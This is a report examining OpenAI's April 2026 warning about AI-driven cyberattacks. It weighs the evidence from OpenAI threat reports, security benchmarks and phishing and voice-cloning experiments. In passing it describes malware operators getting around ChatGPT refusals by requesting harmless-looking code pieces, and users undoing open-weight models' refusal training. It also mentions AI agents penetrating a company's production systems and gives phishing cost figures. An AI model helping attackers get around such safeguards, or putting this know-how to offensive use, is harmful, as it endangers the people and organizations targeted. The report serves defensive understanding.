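# OpenAI's April 2026 warning that AI-driven attacks are shrinking defenders' time to respond

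## What OpenAI said in April 2026

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a nine-page action plan for defending computer systems when both attackers and defenders use artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI warned that malicious actors already rely on AI for several parts of their work and that society has limited time to prepare. AI models with advanced security skills can find flaws for engineers to repair or for intruders to exploit. OpenAI argued that such models should go quickly to many vetted defenders rather than only to a few chosen partners.

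The plan has five pillars: wider access to defensive AI for vetted users, coordination between government and industry, tighter security around the models themselves, monitoring and control after release, and tools ordinary people can use to protect themselves. The plan is not binding. Much of it describes what OpenAI intended to do itself, and the rest consists of requests to governments, such as one for a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threat information. OpenAI said it drew on conversations with security experts in federal and state government and at large companies.

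### Sasha Baker's letter

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's Head of National Security Policy, signed the one-page letter that opens the plan. She previously served in government as Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, senior director for strategic planning at the National Security Council, and national security advisor to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to *Sasha Baker*, a profile from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute where she was a visiting fellow.

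Baker wrote in her letter that AI helps defenders find weaknesses and respond faster, but also helps attackers work at greater scale, with less skill and more sophistication. She cited recent ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and state-backed hacking as signs that the threat is accelerating, but did not name an incident. She called for equipping trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. She rejected treating the new models as too dangerous for broad defensive use, arguing that attackers will not wait, that existing models are already useful for much of this work, and that criminal groups will take up whatever tools they can get.

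Baker had made a similar case publicly earlier that month at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026), she discussed a coming OpenAI model with the working name Spud. She wanted defenders to have a chance to learn what it could do, and perhaps use it to patch serious flaws, as it moved from the lab to wide release.

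### The setting

The plan names no company that had chosen the restrictive policy, but readers in April 2026 would have recognized OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It had just limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually able to find and exploit software flaws, to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners that include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and adds more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced on 14 April that the company was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), its tiered program for vetted users, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could obtain GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. The two companies' policies did differ, but less than the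 rhetoric on either side suggests, because OpenAI also began with a limited release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

Over the following two weeks, OpenAI took this offer to governments. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a demonstration in Washington on 21 April for about 50 federal cyber defenders. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said there that broader access would let organizations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. Briefings for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, were to begin the same week. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reported that when the action plan came out, OpenAI was also starting to offer a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber,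 to the federal government. OpenAI was therefore distributing the remedy it recommended while warning of the threat. That doesn't affect whether attackers use AI as OpenAI described, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the company.

### The five uses

In its one sentence on what attackers do with AI, OpenAI wrote that they use it to improve phishing, automate reconnaissance, speed up malware development, evade detection and run their operations on a larger scale.

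Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get people to give up a password, open a harmful file or transfer money. Attackers can improve it by making the message more convincing, for example by writing it in the victim's own language or fitting it to the victim's job. Reconnaissance is the research an attacker does before an attack to learn who works at the target, which of its machines can be reached from the internet, and what software they run. A person can do all of this by hand, but when it is automated, a program does the searching and sorting.

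Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, spying on a user or locking files until the owner pays a ransom. Attackers develop it faster by having a model write, translate or debug parts of the code. Evading detection means changing the code, or the intruder's behavior inside a network, so that antivirus programs and monitoring systems don't flag it. Scale is the number of targets an attacker can pursue at once with the same people and money.

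Better phishing is a gain in quality, while automated reconnaissance saves labor. OpenAI mentioned speed only for malware, where the gain is in preparing an attack, which may happen weeks before the victim notices anything. Scale is more a result of the others than a separate technique, since an attacker who spends less effort on each target can attack more of them.

The list also omits the discovery of unknown software flaws, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart and started the argument over access. OpenAI described finding vulnerabilities as something AI does for defenders, and it plainly expected attackers to do the same, but its sentence about present misuse covers more ordinary work. The harm OpenAI reported as already under way therefore only partly overlaps with the harm that made the newest models controversial.

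### Frontier, mid-tier and open-weight models

OpenAI added that attackers do not need the best models to do real damage, because "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage." In the plan's usage, a mid-tier model is a capable model that ranks below frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given time. OpenAI named no examples of mid-tier models and gave no test scores to define the tier.

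Both terms are relative, and the models they cover change quickly. GPT-5.4-Cyber was OpenAI's newest security model on 14 April, but it had a successor by 7 May, when the company published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A model can move from the frontier to the middle tier while its capabilities stay the same, and an attacker who could use it before still can.

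"Open-weight" describes who controls a model. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can refuse a request, watch for suspicious use and close an account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and a user with some skill can often undo the model's training to refuse certain requests. An open-weight model may be weak, mid-tier or close to the frontier.

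In the plan, OpenAI listed improving "open-source alternatives" among the reasons why advanced cyber capability would not stay with a few American laboratories for long. It was therefore concerned both that attackers can already benefit from moderately capable models and that the models they can obtain without anyone's permission keep getting better.

### Whose words they are

Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quoted the sentence on the five uses as Baker's, along with the remark about mid-tier systems and three later passages, including the plan's closing warning. The sentence on the five uses comes from an unsigned section on the plan's third page, headed "New Era for Cybersecurity". Baker's signed letter ends on the page before. TechInformed, another trade publication, attributed the list of uses to the document but left out the evasion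 of detection.

The mistake is understandable, since Baker is the only person named in the plan and nothing suggests that she disagrees with any of it. In an interview with CNN's Hadas Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, she called the latest generation of models a "wake-up call" for the security community and a chance to fix weaknesses before such tools reach the wrong hands. "Nobody needs to be panicking," she said, while asking for coordination and urgency. She also objected to keeping these defenses for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". Still, the list of five uses is a corporate statement rather than a former defense official's testimony about attacks she has seen. OpenAI gave no source or figures for the list, although its own threat reports covered the same subject.

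The word "narrowing" comes from Help Net Security's headline and does not appear in the plan. OpenAI wrote on the last page that "we have a limited window of time to get it right." A limited window is not necessarily a shrinking one, and OpenAI gave no earlier and later figures that would show a trend. It also did not say how many months the window would last, or give a figure for how long a defender has to respond to an attack.

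OpenAI itself later adopted the stronger word from the spring headline. On 10 August 2026 it published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, in which it wrote that defenders "have a narrowing window to prepare." Daybreak is its newer name for access to its cyber models. Reading the August wording back into the April text would be a mistake.

### Two meanings of time

"Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

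Response time is the minutes, hours or days a defender has to act before an attack does its damage. If a hospital clerk opens an infected attachment at nine in the morning and the intruder begins to encrypt patient records at noon, the hospital has three hours to notice the intrusion and cut off the affected machine.

Suppose a model with a new skill at finding software flaws reaches vetted defenders in April, and an equally good model becomes free to download in December. For eight months, the defenders can search their systems with a better tool than most attackers have. OpenAI later called this period the defender's window. In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 blog post, OpenAI president Greg Brockman urged organizations to use this time to automate much of their security work.

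Response time and the defenders' lead in AI can change independently. Attackers with mid-tier models may cut the hospital's three hours to one while the lead stays the same. The lead could also disappear without affecting the three hours, if the hospital had spent the eight months fixing the flaws that the newly available model would have found. Investigators learn about response times from records of real intrusions, whereas estimating the lead requires comparing the best models with those that attackers can get.

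In April OpenAI was writing about the window but had not yet named it. The plan's central question is whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors catch up, and the "limited window of time" on its last page refers to the time before they do. The plan mentions response time only as something AI might improve, through faster patching and smarter detection. In February, *Trusted access for cyber*, which launched TAC, had also listed shorter response times among the benefits of capable models. The plan contains no measurement of a fall in the time available during attacks, although Help Net Security's headline could be read to mean that OpenAI had made one.

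OpenAI has defined the window in more than one way. In *The defender's window is closing*, it described the window as the head start that defenders with frontier models have over attackers who use open-weight ones. That head start could last for years if frontier models improve as fast as open-weight ones. In October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called the window a limited opportunity to act before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. That opportunity can end even if defenders always have the better model, because attackers do not need the best model to break into a neglected server.

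OpenAI's confidence in its forecast varied within the April plan. On the third page, it wrote that advanced cyber-capable AI would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. Two pages later, it proposed working with governments to "validate" the long-term risk that competitors in adversarial countries will quickly copy these capabilities. It proposed the same for the near-term risk that malicious actors already spread their work across several models, accounts and platforms.

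## The evidence OpenAI had published

The plan links to supporting material only twice, both times several pages after the sentence on the five uses. The sixth page links to a February 2026 threat report in the part about securing OpenAI's own systems, and the eighth links to a post about spotting scams.

The plan's one usage figure on threats also concerns scams. OpenAI wrote that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about one such message a month for every 60 users. Some of these requests were presumably about genuine messages, such as one from the user's bank. The figure does not show how many scams criminals wrote with AI, or whether that number was rising.

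OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), an edition of its regular threat report, estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as much to identify scams as to carry them out. That figure is an upper limit, OpenAI gave no method alongside it, and the company can only count the scammers it recognizes. Even at that ratio, use by scammers could be large. If the ratio still held in April 2026 and referred to messages, 15 million scam checks a month would imply at least five million messages a month in aid of scams. This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not say what unit it had counted.

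### The February 2026 report

The link on the sixth page leads to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a short announcement dated 25 February. According to the announcement, attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. This gives some support to the plan's remark that malicious actors spread their activity across models, accounts and platforms.

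OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers two scams, four covert influence operations (campaigns that hide who is behind a political message) and one attempt to approach people in the United States. Its table of contents lists no cases of malware or breaking into computer systems.

The American case most closely matches the plan's list. Users of a small set of accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT to draft emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to take paid consulting work. They also asked where federal offices were and how to install face-swapping software. These requests resemble phishing and the research that precedes it, but OpenAI could not determine whether anyone sent the emails and found no evidence of a reply.

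The report's best evidence of scale is a romance scam run from Cambodia against Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posed as a receptionist and passed targets on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The scam did not require breaking into a computer. The scammers' notes suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify those numbers.

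In the longest case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations". Despite the name, these were harassment and propaganda directed at dissidents and foreign politicians. Hacking comes up only in the user's claim that the teams had hacked dissidents' livestreams.

OpenAI's report also gives a reason not to equate volume with effect. A Russia-linked user generated seven posts for the social network X from one prompt, and investigators found six of them online. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000, a difference OpenAI attributed to how many followers each account had. AI had made the posts easy to produce, but the operators still needed an audience. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* similarly described the report as showing AI being added to fraud and influence operations that follow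 long-standing tactics.

### Three cyber cases from October 2025

OpenAI's own evidence on malware is in its October 2025 report, which the plan does not link to. Between February 2024 and that report, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Three of the report's case studies concern cyber operations. The earlier June edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), also included cyber threats among its ten cases. In all these cases, OpenAI can read what a user asked and what the model returned, but usually has to infer what the user did next.

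One case concerned a Russian-speaking malware developer. OpenAI concluded that a single operator was managing several accounts. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The operator wanted help developing password-stealing programs and a remote-access trojan, which gives an intruder control of someone else's computer, and hiding malware from security software. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, including exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). But it supplied smaller pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, which OpenAI thought the operator had probably assembled elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk. OpenAI could not verify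 anything the operator did outside ChatGPT.

In another case, Korean-language operators ran the accounts. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, in which attackers sent targeted phishing emails to South Korean diplomatic missions. The language, working hours and themes fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts to them. The operators asked for help with malware and with command and control, the channel through which an intruder sends orders to infected machines. They also drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency. Many of their requests could have come from an ordinary software developer. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign Trellix described.

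The case OpenAI called "Phish and Scripts" involved Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly sent phishing messages. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The users asked for polite, professional emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and for help fixing their malware and setting up existing scanning tools. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated; for example, they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. They also researched how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, but OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead.

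OpenAI described specific refusals only in the Russian-language case. For the other two, it gave only a general statement in the report's summary that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests. The table compares the three groups' requests with the plan's five uses. The last column is a judgment of how well the cases support each use.

| Use in the plan | Russian-language case | Korean-language case | Chinese-language case | Support |
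|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve phishing | None described | Draft emails in Korean, imitation verification pages | Emails in several languages, adjusted to local style | Good evidence of use, none of how many victims responded |
| Automate reconnaissance | None described | None described | Help with existing scanning tools; research into automatic target lists | Thin: one case, with the fullest automation unconfirmed |
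| Accelerate malware development | Components for remote control and password theft | Debugging and components | Repairs and basic prototypes | Good evidence of use in all three, no measure of time saved |
| Evade detection | Code meant to disguise malware | Experiments with disguising web pages | Simple changes to hide code and traffic | Fair: the requests are clear, their success is unknown |
| Increase scale | One operator with a small number of accounts | Many accounts active in short periods | Interest in mass phishing, unconfirmed | Very thin: no count of attacks, targets or victims |

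The row on scale has the weakest evidence. To show that AI had increased the scale of an operation, an investigator would need to compare how many targets the group attacked before and after it had the model, and OpenAI did not make that comparison. The October report has better evidence on fraud, where OpenAI said that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly for scaling and efficiency. Fraudsters work by sending text to strangers, so a model that writes and translates is obviously useful to them. Showing that AI does the same for intrusions requires separate evidence, which other organizations have partly provided.

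### Efficiency without new capability

In the three cases, OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. It wrote that the Chinese-language group mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work it was already doing. The benefits were probably fewer language errors, quicker routine code and faster adjustments when something failed. Half a year later, the company warned that society had limited time to prepare.

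The October finding is consistent with the plan's list. AI gives attackers a new capability when it lets them do something they couldn't do before, such as breaking into a system that had always kept them out, and makes them more efficient when it lets them do the same work with less time, money or effort. "Improve", "automate", "accelerate" and "increase" all describe doing familiar things better, faster or more often, and attackers were evading detection long before AI, so OpenAI could truthfully report all five uses without having seen any new method of attack.

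The October finding also depends on a demanding baseline. In the Russian-language case, OpenAI asked whether its models had supplied anything the operator could not have found in public sources. That test does not measure uplift, the difference AI makes to a particular attacker. Suppose a beginner would need three weeks to work through free online tutorials, and a model gets the same person to the same point in an afternoon. The model has added nothing by the public-sources test, even though the beginner might have given up before finishing the tutorials. OpenAI's cases don't show how often this happens. The Russian-speaking operator already knew a good deal, and the other two clusters overlapped with established campaigns, so the cases are weak support for Baker's statement that AI lets attackers manage with less skill.

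The effect of an efficiency gain depends on how much of the attacker's work it covers. A hypothetical gang might spend 10 hours per victim preparing emails and malware, and another 30 moving through the network, stealing data and negotiating a ransom. If AI halves the preparation time, the total falls from 40 hours to 35, so in 1,400 hours the gang can attack 40 victims instead of 35. That increase of about 14 percent is harmful but far from transformative. If preparation were the whole job, as it nearly is for someone who sends scam messages in bulk, halving it would double the output.

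The effect on defenders' time is even less direct. Most of the help in OpenAI's cases came before an attack, and response time starts only once an attack is under way. A hospital may still lose time if its security staff have to handle more attacks at once, or if an intruder uses a model to fix a failed tool during a break-in. Both are plausible, but OpenAI documented neither in the October cases.

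Gains in speed justify telling defenders to expect more attacks and better-written ones, but they do not show that defenders have limited time to prepare, since a slow improvement in efficiency has no obvious deadline. To show that, OpenAI needed evidence that AI was on the way to giving attackers abilities they did not have.

### Test scores

OpenAI had published some evidence of that kind in December 2025, though the plan does not cite it. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant has to find and exploit a weakness in a purpose-built system, usually to recover a hidden piece of text that proves success. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, scored 76 percent in November.

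OpenAI said it expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. It defined a model at that level as one that can either develop a working remote attack on a well-defended system through a flaw unknown to the system's makers, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company or industrial site, aimed at real-world effects.

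These results explain the urgency of OpenAI's April warning much better than the threat reports do. They also make the reassurance in the October report outdated, since it appeared before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That report found that attackers got no novel capability from the models of mid-2025, but they might well get one from a later model. The February report contained no cyber case that could update that finding.

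The scores are limited evidence about attackers, though. Capture-the-flag challenges are designed to be solvable, and there is usually no security team trying to throw the participant out. Solving more of them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into more real companies. The scores also measure what a model can do for a tester, while criminals who use ChatGPT face refusals, monitoring and the loss of their accounts.

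As of December 2026, the scores from 2025 are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model of that name was released in September 2026, reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a different security test, so that test can no longer distinguish the model from a better one. Findings from outside such benchmarks matter more. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them. "Critical" is the level above "High" in OpenAI's classification. OpenAI's models had also shown such skills outside a test environment when, by Brockman's account, AI agents penetrated the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

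OpenAI's December 2025 forecast was therefore right about capability. By September 2026, frontier models could clearly do more than improve emails and speed up debugging. But OpenAI's published cases showed much less change in how much criminals were benefiting from these capabilities.

### The later threat reports

The threat reports that followed the plan were mostly about propaganda and fraud. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* announced the removal of two clusters of accounts, probably from China. The operators of one had posted comments blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. The full report, *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), described requests for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. These requests are firmer evidence of automation than the unconfirmed phishing plan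 of October 2025, but the operators were trying to spread messages, not break into networks.

In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes. A month later, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. The accounts appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

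OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, again described two influence operations and no intrusion. Russian operators ran a research center in Latin America as a front, and Iranian operators placed articles under the names of invented journalists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the company was struck by how closely both resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the workflows easier. OpenAI had reached nearly the same judgment about hackers a year earlier.

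These reports strengthened the case that AI helps with volume and routine work, particularly for people whose work is persuasion. They included no new account of criminals using ChatGPT to build malware. None of the nine headlines from August and September 2026 on *Security*, OpenAI's list of security news, announces one either. The closest is for a post about a campaign to copy OpenAI's models by training other models on their output.

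The shortage of cases involving such criminals in OpenAI's reports could reflect less misuse, better-hidden misuse, or misuse somewhere else. OpenAI chooses which investigations to publish, and the harmless-looking requests that made up most of the October 2025 cases are hard to tell from normal programming. Attackers who grew tired of refusals could also have moved to open-weight models, where OpenAI would not see them.

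OpenAI later wrote in *The defender's window is closing* that fleets of AI agents can exploit weaknesses on a larger scale, and long before a security process that waits for human decisions can find and patch them. The results of 2026 make that a credible description of what agents can do, but the row for scale in the table above requires a documented group of attackers who did it.

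## How AI helps with phishing and reconnaissance

Before breaking in, an attacker has a lot of reading and writing to do, and language models are good at both. The benefit is easiest to measure in phishing, because researchers can send people harmless test messages and count the clicks.

### The steps of a phishing attack

A phisher chooses targets, researches them, invents a pretext (a false reason for getting in touch), writes a message and sends it from a plausible address. If someone clicks, the attacker still has to obtain a password or payment, or get malware running on the victim's device. A language model can help the attacker research targets, invent pretexts and write messages faster. It can also translate messages and reply to many victims at once.

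AI helps much less with delivering phishing messages. Mail providers judge a message partly by the reputation of the account and domain that sent it. A new domain hasn't built a good reputation, and filters soon block one that sends too much, so the attacker has to keep buying new ones. Even a victim who clicks may balk at typing in a password, and the password may be useless if the account also asks for a code from the owner's phone.

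Attackers can get around such codes. *UAT-11985* (Chen, 2026) describes a campaign that the security group Cisco Talos identified against people affiliated with Taiwanese research organizations. The attackers posed as academic and policy institutions and sent AI-assisted lures based on public events. They targeted Google accounts by placing a server between the victim and the real login page. The server immediately relayed what the victim typed, so a code still worked when it arrived. The relay is an older technique that doesn't need AI.

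### Trials of AI-written emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on every step of spear phishing, or phishing tailored to its target. The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on a link in an ordinary phishing email. The rate was 54 percent both for an email by human experts and for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote on its own, and 56 percent when a person could correct the tool's work.

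Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click moved the rate by four percentage points, and the equal rates are weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts. The experts also wrote one message about interdisciplinary research for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same trial, with the same participants and click rates.

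For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of the volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked. The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that they do so more often than other phishing.

A much larger experiment separated the effect of AI writing from the effect of personalization. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that regularly sends its staff mock phishing emails as training, and targeted all 7,741 employees. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own hardware to build a profile from search results and write an individual message for most of the employees who had information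 about them online. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

AI made no visible difference to the generic emails, but it made personalization possible for thousands of people. Czybik and colleagues said personalization almost tripled the click rate. That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because most recipients of generic emails had no public profile and may be less likely to click. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.3 to 7.6 percent of staff with a public profile, depending on the group.

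In the German experiment, the human writer did more than twice as well as the models, unlike in the 2024 trial. The person wrote each email individually, and the models were small even for their time. An attacker in December 2026 can download much stronger ones, so 10 percent is not an upper limit. The university had also warned staff to expect mock phishing, which probably lowered the rates. But it let the emails bypass its spam filter, so the experiment did not test whether they would normally reach inboxes.

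Researchers can avoid some of the ethical problems of deceiving people by surveying them instead. In a survey for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-generated emails based on public social media data as less suspicious than real phishing emails. But people who know they are judging emails for a study may notice things they would miss when busy.

### What a click costs

In the German experiment, personalizing an email with AI cost just under $0.03 in searches and computing, and doing it by hand took seven minutes. The cost comparison below values that time at two average hourly wages that Heiding and colleagues used in 2024, $34.55 for the United States and $5.47 for Russia. It also adds their estimate of one cent per email for new domains. The generic email is a template, so writing it costs close to nothing per recipient.

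| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 |
| Personalized by hand, US wage | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.70 |
| Personalized by hand, Russian wage | $0.65 | 24.2% | $2.68 |
| Generic template | $0.01 | 4.1% | $0.24 |

AI makes each click on a personalized phishing email about 42 times cheaper to get at American wages and nearly 7 times cheaper at Russian wages. Template emails are cheaper still, but an attacker targeting one company with 3,000 employees can expect about 300 clicks from AI-personalized emails and only about 120 from a template. Personalization therefore matters most to attackers with specific targets, since those who will take money from anyone can send more spam instead.

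In their economic model, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payoff, averaging $136. On that assumption, each paying victim would cost the attacker $17 with AI, $114 by hand at the Russian wage and $711 by hand at the American wage. Manual spear phishing would barely make money at the Russian wage and would lose money at the American one. The 2.35 percent is only a guess, since it comes from legitimate online marketing. The calculations also leave out the attacker's work after the click and the cost of building the AI tool, which the researchers put at about $16,000. Their widely quoted estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on similar assumptions.

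### Voice phishing

In voice phishing, the attacker calls the victim, often posing as a bank, a colleague or a relative. A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, which has limited the number of calls attackers can make. AI can take over the conversation by turning the victim's speech into text, having a language model write a reply, and reading the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. It can also clone a specific person's voice from a recording. The attacker still needs a working phone number and someone who picks up, and a careful listener can hang up and call back on a number they already trust.

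In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI system that makes voice-phishing calls and tested it on 240 people, who played employees of an invented company. It got sensitive information from 52 percent of them, including 77 percent of those who had received no warning and 33 percent of those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. However, the information was fictitious, so participants lost nothing by giving it away.

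*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.5 percent of 4,100 American adults said they would or might comply after judging recordings or transcripts of scam calls. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives 36.1 percent for the most effective scam, in which a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6 percent, so a good story may matter as much as the technology. These figures reflect what participants said they would do, without a live caller pressuring them.

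By the same summary's estimate, an attacker paying human callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using the better AI systems would make $1 to $3. At that rate, the attacker would have to run the system around the clock for most of a year or longer to recover the cost of building it. AI calling was therefore barely worthwhile by this estimate, although cheaper or more persuasive models would quickly make it more profitable.

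Cloned voices are already good enough to fool strangers. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested 604 listeners in two experiments. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real, they recognized clones as AI about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a small study with generic AI voices by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), 22 people classified 16 clips of scam calls as human or AI and got 37.5 percent right.

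A relative may be harder to deceive with a cloned voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that the listeners in its experiments had never heard the real speakers, and that people know the voice of a friend or partner much better. Help desk staff at a large company are usually in the same position as those listeners, because they answer calls from employees they have never met.

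### Why email phishing fell as AI improved

Mandiant, a Google business, investigates break-ins. In cases where it could identify how intruders first got in, email phishing accounted for 22 percent in 2022, 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Voice phishing rose to 11 percent in 2025, second only to exploits, at 32 percent.

These figures are consistent with the experiments, because an attacker's success depends on how many emails get through as well as on the click rate. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 emails, half of them get through, and 4 percent of those recipients click, for a total of 20 clicks. If AI makes the emails more convincing and raises the click rate to 10 percent, but better defenses let only 100 through, the attacker gets 10 clicks.

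Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives essentially this explanation, linking the fall to better automated controls. This is plausible, but when Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 of their emails to the German university's commercial filters, the filters flagged only one. Controls that judge wording evidently fail to catch well-written text. The improvement probably comes from other controls, such as sender checks, blocking of harmful files, and logins that need more than a password. The researchers noted that a filter could have caught their campaign by its recurring sender names.

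Attackers have also turned to phone calls. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* explains that live conversations are harder for automated controls to stop than bulk email. In some of Mandiant's cases, callers posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset the employees' passwords. The shift is even clearer in attacks on cloud services, where voice phishing accounted for 23 percent of intrusions, more than any other method, and email phishing for 15 percent, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

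Growth in other routes can also lower email's share, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If Mandiant had seen 22 email cases out of 100 in 2022 and the same 22 in 2025, its total caseload would have had to grow to about 367 for the share to fall to 6 percent. Mandiant's clients also don't represent all victims. A company that suffers a serious intrusion may hire its investigators, but a retiree who loses savings to an email scam won't, and such scams may well have increased.

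The rise in voice phishing should not be credited to AI, because the help-desk calls need only a confident human impostor. A Gartner survey suggests that fake voices and videos are common. Kobie (2026) reports in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* that 41 percent of chief information security officers surveyed said they had faced AI deepfake attacks in the previous year. But these are self-reports, and people often suspect AI where there is none. In the study of 4,100 Americans, listeners correctly identified human callers less than half the time. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

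### Research on people

Before writing a personalized lure, an attacker wants to know who can approve a payment or reset a password, and what kind of message that person would expect. A model can run the searches, pick out the results about the right person and summarize them in a profile. It cannot find unpublished information, and it sometimes confuses people who have the same name.

In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, the AI tool produced an accurate and useful profile in 88 percent of cases and researched the wrong person in 4 percent. The researchers also profiled four targets by hand, which took an average of 23 minutes each, more than twice as long as writing the email. AI therefore saves a spear phisher the most time on research. However, the tool's task was easier because participants had already given their university and field of work.

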